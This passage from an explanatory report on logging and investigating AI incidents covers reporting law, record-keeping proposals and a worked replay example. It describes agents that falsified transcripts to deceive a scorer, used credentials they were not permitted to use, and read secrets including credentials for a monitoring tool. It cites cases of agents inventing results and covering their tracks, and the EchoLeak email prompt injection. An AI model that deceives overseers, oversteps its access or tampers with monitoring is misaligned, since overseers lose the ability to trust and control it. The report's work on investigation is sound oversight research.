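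On the Commission's forms, a company first describes what went wrong and the likely cause, and can leave the definite root cause for its final report. The OECD's proposed form is more ambitious because it includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's approach seems better for a first report. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o changed within days, and a company that has to choose a category early may be reluctant to change it.

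### California's law and internal research models

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, meaning the most powerful general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident that count:

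- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

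New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, uses the same definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to tell whether such laws cover a model that a company never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies once a company places a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so Article 55 might apply to their part in the attack if the theft of private data and code counts as a "serious incident". That is open to argument, because the Act's definition covers breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Act's logging rules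 would not have helped, because they cover only high-risk systems that a company has supplied or put into use.

California's definition depends on what a frontier model did, so a model that its developer hasn't released can qualify. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so the fourth kind of incident is the most likely fit. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their transcripts to deceive a scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents meant to deceive OpenAI itself and whether their behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk. The duty to report may therefore depend on the agents' motives, which METR and OpenAI disagree about.

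### What researchers and standards bodies propose

Ezell and colleagues start from the causes an investigator might want to test and work back to the records needed. They divide these records into three groups:

- **Activity logs:** every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the written reasoning, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version and settings, a list of changes to the model and its software, and a way for investigators to run the system.
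- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025, illustrates the need for such logs. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The right repair may depend on which of these happened. The public information isn't enough to tell, but a log of the email, the model's reasoning and its output, in sequence, might be.

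The state of an agent's tools is easy to overlook. If an agent uses a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots. Ezell and colleagues note that these may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. An investigator who reads only the later session's log could take the agreement for granted or blame the agent for it.

Their list of records for individual incidents is the most complete of these proposals, but it omits some information needed to test claims about order. It includes timestamps but not the clock error, so a reader can't apply the rule that two timestamps must differ by more than 2e. It also lacks a specific record of which agent read another agent's message. The three researchers published the list as a conference paper, and companies aren't obliged to adopt it.

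At a workshop in 2026, Sidhu and colleagues presented proposals that they call an initial response to the gaps they found. Their monitoring guidelines add a timestamped record of every change to a system, including changes to its safety filters, its access to tools and the approvals for its release. Anthropic's engineers could have used such a record in 2025 to match complaints about Claude with recent changes. The guidelines also call for logs that reveal tampering and a note wherever the timing of harm is imprecise.

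Their reporting template is better suited to questions of order than the Commission's forms. A company marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The template defines an incident as over when the system returns to normal. The company describes what the system did without explaining why, and gives suspected causes in a separate part. First, follow-up and final reports share a number, so readers can see what changed. But the template still requires only dates, "as precisely as possible", not a list of timed events.

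Automatic monitoring can't supply all of this information. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies should therefore log when users' complaints arrive, using the same clock as for everything else.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines record formats that many companies use to follow a request through their servers. Each operation, called a span, has an identifier, a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of the parent operation that began it. If an agent calls a model and the model's answer leads to a web search, the calls become linked spans. Such a link establishes that the parent started first, even if the recorded times are wrong. Developers can also add links between separate tasks, which could connect one agent's message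 with another agent's reading of it.

In 2025 OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents still had "development" status, meaning their field names could change. They also let each developer decide whether to record the text of prompts and answers, so a company could follow them fully and have an exact record of when an agent called a tool, but not of what the agent had just read. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC were also still drafting a broader standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, that year. Until companies share a standard, each can decide for itself what counts as an event.

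### A minimum record

In most cases where investigators could not settle the order of failures, they lacked one or more of a few items. The list below combines those items with the proposals.

| Record | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| A sequence number for every action, and a synchronised time with its clock error | Which of two actions came first |
| The sender of each message, everyone who read it, and when | Whether one agent could have influenced another through that message |
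| The versions of the model, instructions and tools, with a dated list of changes | Whether a failure began before or after a change |
| Saved states from which the system can restart | Whether an earlier event contributed to a later one |
| Marks for missing data, with the reason if known | Whether nothing happened or the record is incomplete |
| Storage that no one can alter unnoticed | Whether someone changed the record later |
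| Complete records of some runs without an incident | Whether a failure makes harm more likely or is merely common |

A sequence number on each action puts one agent's actions in order without a clock, and a time allows comparison with other agents' actions. METR had the sequence in each transcript but had to estimate most of the times. Sequence numbers also make missing entries visible, since a log that jumps from action 41 to action 43 has lost one. Each action needs one time for its start and another for its result. If only one is logged, it may be unclear what that time marks, as with the generators in 2003.

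The software should record that an agent has read a message at the moment it puts the message into the model's input. Such a record is strong evidence that the message could have influenced the agent. A missing record is weaker evidence that it could not have, because agents may have other channels, as they did in July.

An empty log can mean that a monitor found nothing or that it was switched off, much like the missing patrol records at Grayrigg. If the monitor writes a short entry every minute to confirm that it is running, readers can tell the two apart.

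Tamper-evident logs usually give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Any change to an entry changes its fingerprint and all later ones, so if someone edits entry 500, the stored fingerprints from that entry onward no longer match the log. Someone could hide the edit by recalculating those fingerprints, but the company can make this detectable by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside body.

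The Hugging Face incident shows why the logs also need to be out of the agents' reach. According to The Next Web, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alarm in June. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical. Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when it was written, so the server that carries out a command should keep its own record, which investigators can compare with the agent's.

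*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up harmless explanations. Investigators can test such explanations by replaying the incident, but they need saved copies of the agent's files, messages and settings, and access to the same model. After the July attack, neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers had that access. A company can keep a dangerous model out of everyday research and still let investigators run it in isolation.

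The company should choose ordinary runs at random before it knows how they will end. Otherwise, it will be selecting them by outcome, as the incident databases do.

### One hypothesis from start to finish

Suppose a company tests 20 agents in a closed environment. One of them, agent 7, logs in to a database with a password it has no permission to use. An engineer suspects that a missed alert made this possible. Before anyone studies the logs, the investigators write down the hypothesis:

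*An alert reached the engineer on duty before the login. The engineer did not respond before the login. The company's normal response, five minutes after the alert, would have made such a login much less likely.*

The normal response is to close the agent's outside connection, tell all the agents that outside access is forbidden and let the test continue. The investigators have to specify this, because a response that ended the test would make the claim true by definition.

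These are the entries that matter:

| Source | Recorded time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 7, action 212 | 14:02:10.0 | Connects to an outside website |
| Monitor | 14:02:31.4 | Creates an alert about action 212 |
| Alert system | 14:02:33.0 | Delivers the alert to the engineer |
| Agent 7, action 228 | 14:06:48.7 | Reads a message from agent 12 that contains the password |
| Database | 14:09:03.9 | Accepts the login |
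| Agent 7, action 240 | 14:09:05.2 | Sends the login request |
| Alert system | 14:31:50.0 | Engineer opens the alert |

The database seems to have accepted the login 1.3 seconds before the agent requested it. The clock error is 0.5 seconds for the agents' server and 2 seconds for the other machines. Timestamps from the server and another machine therefore establish the order of events only if they differ by more than the sum of these errors, 2.5 seconds. The 1.3-second difference is consistent with the request coming first, and the database's entry contains the number of action 240, which proves that it did.

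The alert reached the engineer 6 minutes and 32 seconds before the agent sent the request, so that order is certain. The engineer opened the alert more than 22 minutes after the login. The hypothesis has passed its test of time order, but three other findings would have refuted it:

- The login came before the alert.
- The engineer had read the alert and dismissed it before the login. The failure would then be a wrong decision, not a missed alert.
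- The login came less than five minutes after the alert, too soon for the normal response to prevent it.

The answer depends on the limit being five minutes. Under a 30-minute limit like OpenAI's new one, the engineer could have missed the alert and acted 23 minutes after the login without breaking the rule. An investigator might then reasonably blame the time limit rather than the missed alert.

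The replay tests the causal part. The investigators restore the test to its state at 14:02:33, when the alert arrived. They have to restore all 20 agents, because agent 12, which supplied the password, had not set off an alert. They replace the real database and website with simulated services. In one version no one responds, and in the other the normal response comes after five minutes. They run each version 50 times, for two hours each time, and count the runs in which any agent logs in with a password it has no permission to use.

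They also decide beforehand that "much less likely" means a fall of at least 25 percentage points. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the fall in each comparison. The replay supports the hypothesis if the whole interval is above 25 points and refutes it if the whole interval is below 25.

| Logins with no response | Logins with the normal response | Fall in percentage points | Result |
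|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 48 (range 32 to 64) | Supported |
| 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 (range 1 to 39) | Undecided; more runs needed |
| 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 2 (range −17 to 21) | Refuted |

The last result is quite possible. In AISI's replays, clarifications alone did not stop Mythos 5. Closing one connection may likewise fail to stop agents that can get the password from one another.

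If hardly any run without a response leads to a login, the comparison can't settle the question. Either the replay left out something important, or the original login was a rare accident. The investigators should therefore also decide in advance how often the login must recur for the test to count.

Even a clear result applies only to this incident. To support the claim that missed alerts regularly lead to unauthorised actions, the company would need its records of ordinary runs. Suppose such actions followed 8 of 400 alerts (2%) left unanswered for more than five minutes, and 8 of 1,600 (0.5%) that got a quick response. That difference fits the claim, but it could also arise if slow responses are more common at night, when the company runs its riskiest tests. The company could rule out this explanation in a simulated environment by choosing at random which alerts get a quick response.

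### The same test applied to OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI staff saw two warnings before the Hugging Face attack and responded with decisions that now look wrong, so neither warning is an example of a missed alert. The Next Web reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Staff also saw the alarm of 27 June. Both warnings came long before the attack, so the order of events is certain.

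It is also harder to say whether acting on the June alarm would have prevented the attack, because the attack came from a later run. Stopping the June run would have prevented it only if OpenAI had also closed the agents' route to the internet or changed how it ran the next test. OpenAI has acknowledged, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, which is a weaker claim than saying that response would have prevented the attack. Without the research model, no one can replay the attack to find out.

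### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Complete logs contain what people typed, which may include medical details, passwords or business plans. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies publish only redacted logs and keep the full ones for investigators. Sidhu and colleagues recommend replacing names with codes, but warn that attackers can sometimes still identify people. Companies also have agreements with some customers to store none of their data, so an incident involving those customers may leave nothing to investigate.

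Keeping everything for the same length of time is a poor compromise. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its rules. The AI Act's six months would be a clear improvement for many incidents, but Anthropic traced one of its 2025 faults to code from the previous December, more than eight months before users felt the full effect. A list of software changes contains little personal information, so a company could keep it for many years and delete conversations much sooner.

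The same division works for agents' logs. If a company's agents carry out 100 million actions a day, and each entry takes 200 bytes for the number, times, versions and message links, a year's entries take 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The text that goes with each action would take 100 times as much space if it averaged 20,000 bytes. The company could delete the text after a few months and keep its fingerprint, which an investigator could use to check that a copy later obtained from a user was genuine. The short entries still carry some privacy risk, since times and identifiers can reveal what a person was doing, but they expose much less than the text.

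A better objection to saving agents' states is the amount of storage it requires. If one agent's state takes 5 gigabytes, saving the states of 10,000 agents every hour takes 50 terabytes an hour. A company could instead save a state only at the start of each run, before any permission change and whenever a monitor raises an alert, and delete it after a month if nothing has gone wrong. Investigators would then have no saved state to start from for some incidents, but they would have one for most incidents that a monitor noticed.

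Trade secrets are mainly a reason to limit who sees a record, and a weak reason not to keep it. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used the research model, and METR had to paraphrase some of the agents' reasoning. These omissions hardly make it harder to reconstruct the order of events during the attack, but they do make it harder to work out how the behaviour arose in training. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises or use a restricted connection to the model.

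Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full traces of the July attack would contain stolen credentials and private data belonging to Hugging Face and its users. Publishing only the times, senders, readers and types of action would avoid most of the harm of exposing this data and still let outsiders check the order of events.

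### Who gets to see the records

METR published its proposals for independent investigations on 28 July 2026, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for. The comparison below shows how much of that access METR then received.

| Access METR proposed | What METR had at OpenAI |
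|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts; no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Origins in training were out of scope |
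| Retraining with parts of the data removed, for the most thorough investigations | Origins in training were out of scope |

METR received most of what it needed to establish the order of events, but little of what it needed to test their causes. It said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts. Its six days at OpenAI were an investigation of this narrower kind. METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically. In May 2026 it had reported 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, the agents invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

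Companies still have to consent to all of this. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, said the report wasn't independent because OpenAI could remove content it didn't like. METR's open disagreement with OpenAI about motives is evidence against the commenter's claim, but another company could refuse to give outside investigators access.

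Politicians have made similar complaints. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley, who is investigating the incident, accused OpenAI of redacting many important details from its report. Rep. Casar's office complained in its *Oversight letter to OpenAI* that the company had not released the relevant logs. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.

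Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The body could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR, while protecting developers' legitimate interests. Arnold and Llerena point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident.

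Legal powers to demand records would remove the dependence on goodwill, but investigators can only demand records that exist. In Tempe, even the NTSB, which has legal powers, had to rely on Uber's data. Aviation investigators have better evidence partly because regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders. A new body for AI would need a similar rule specifying in advance what companies must record, including during internal tests.
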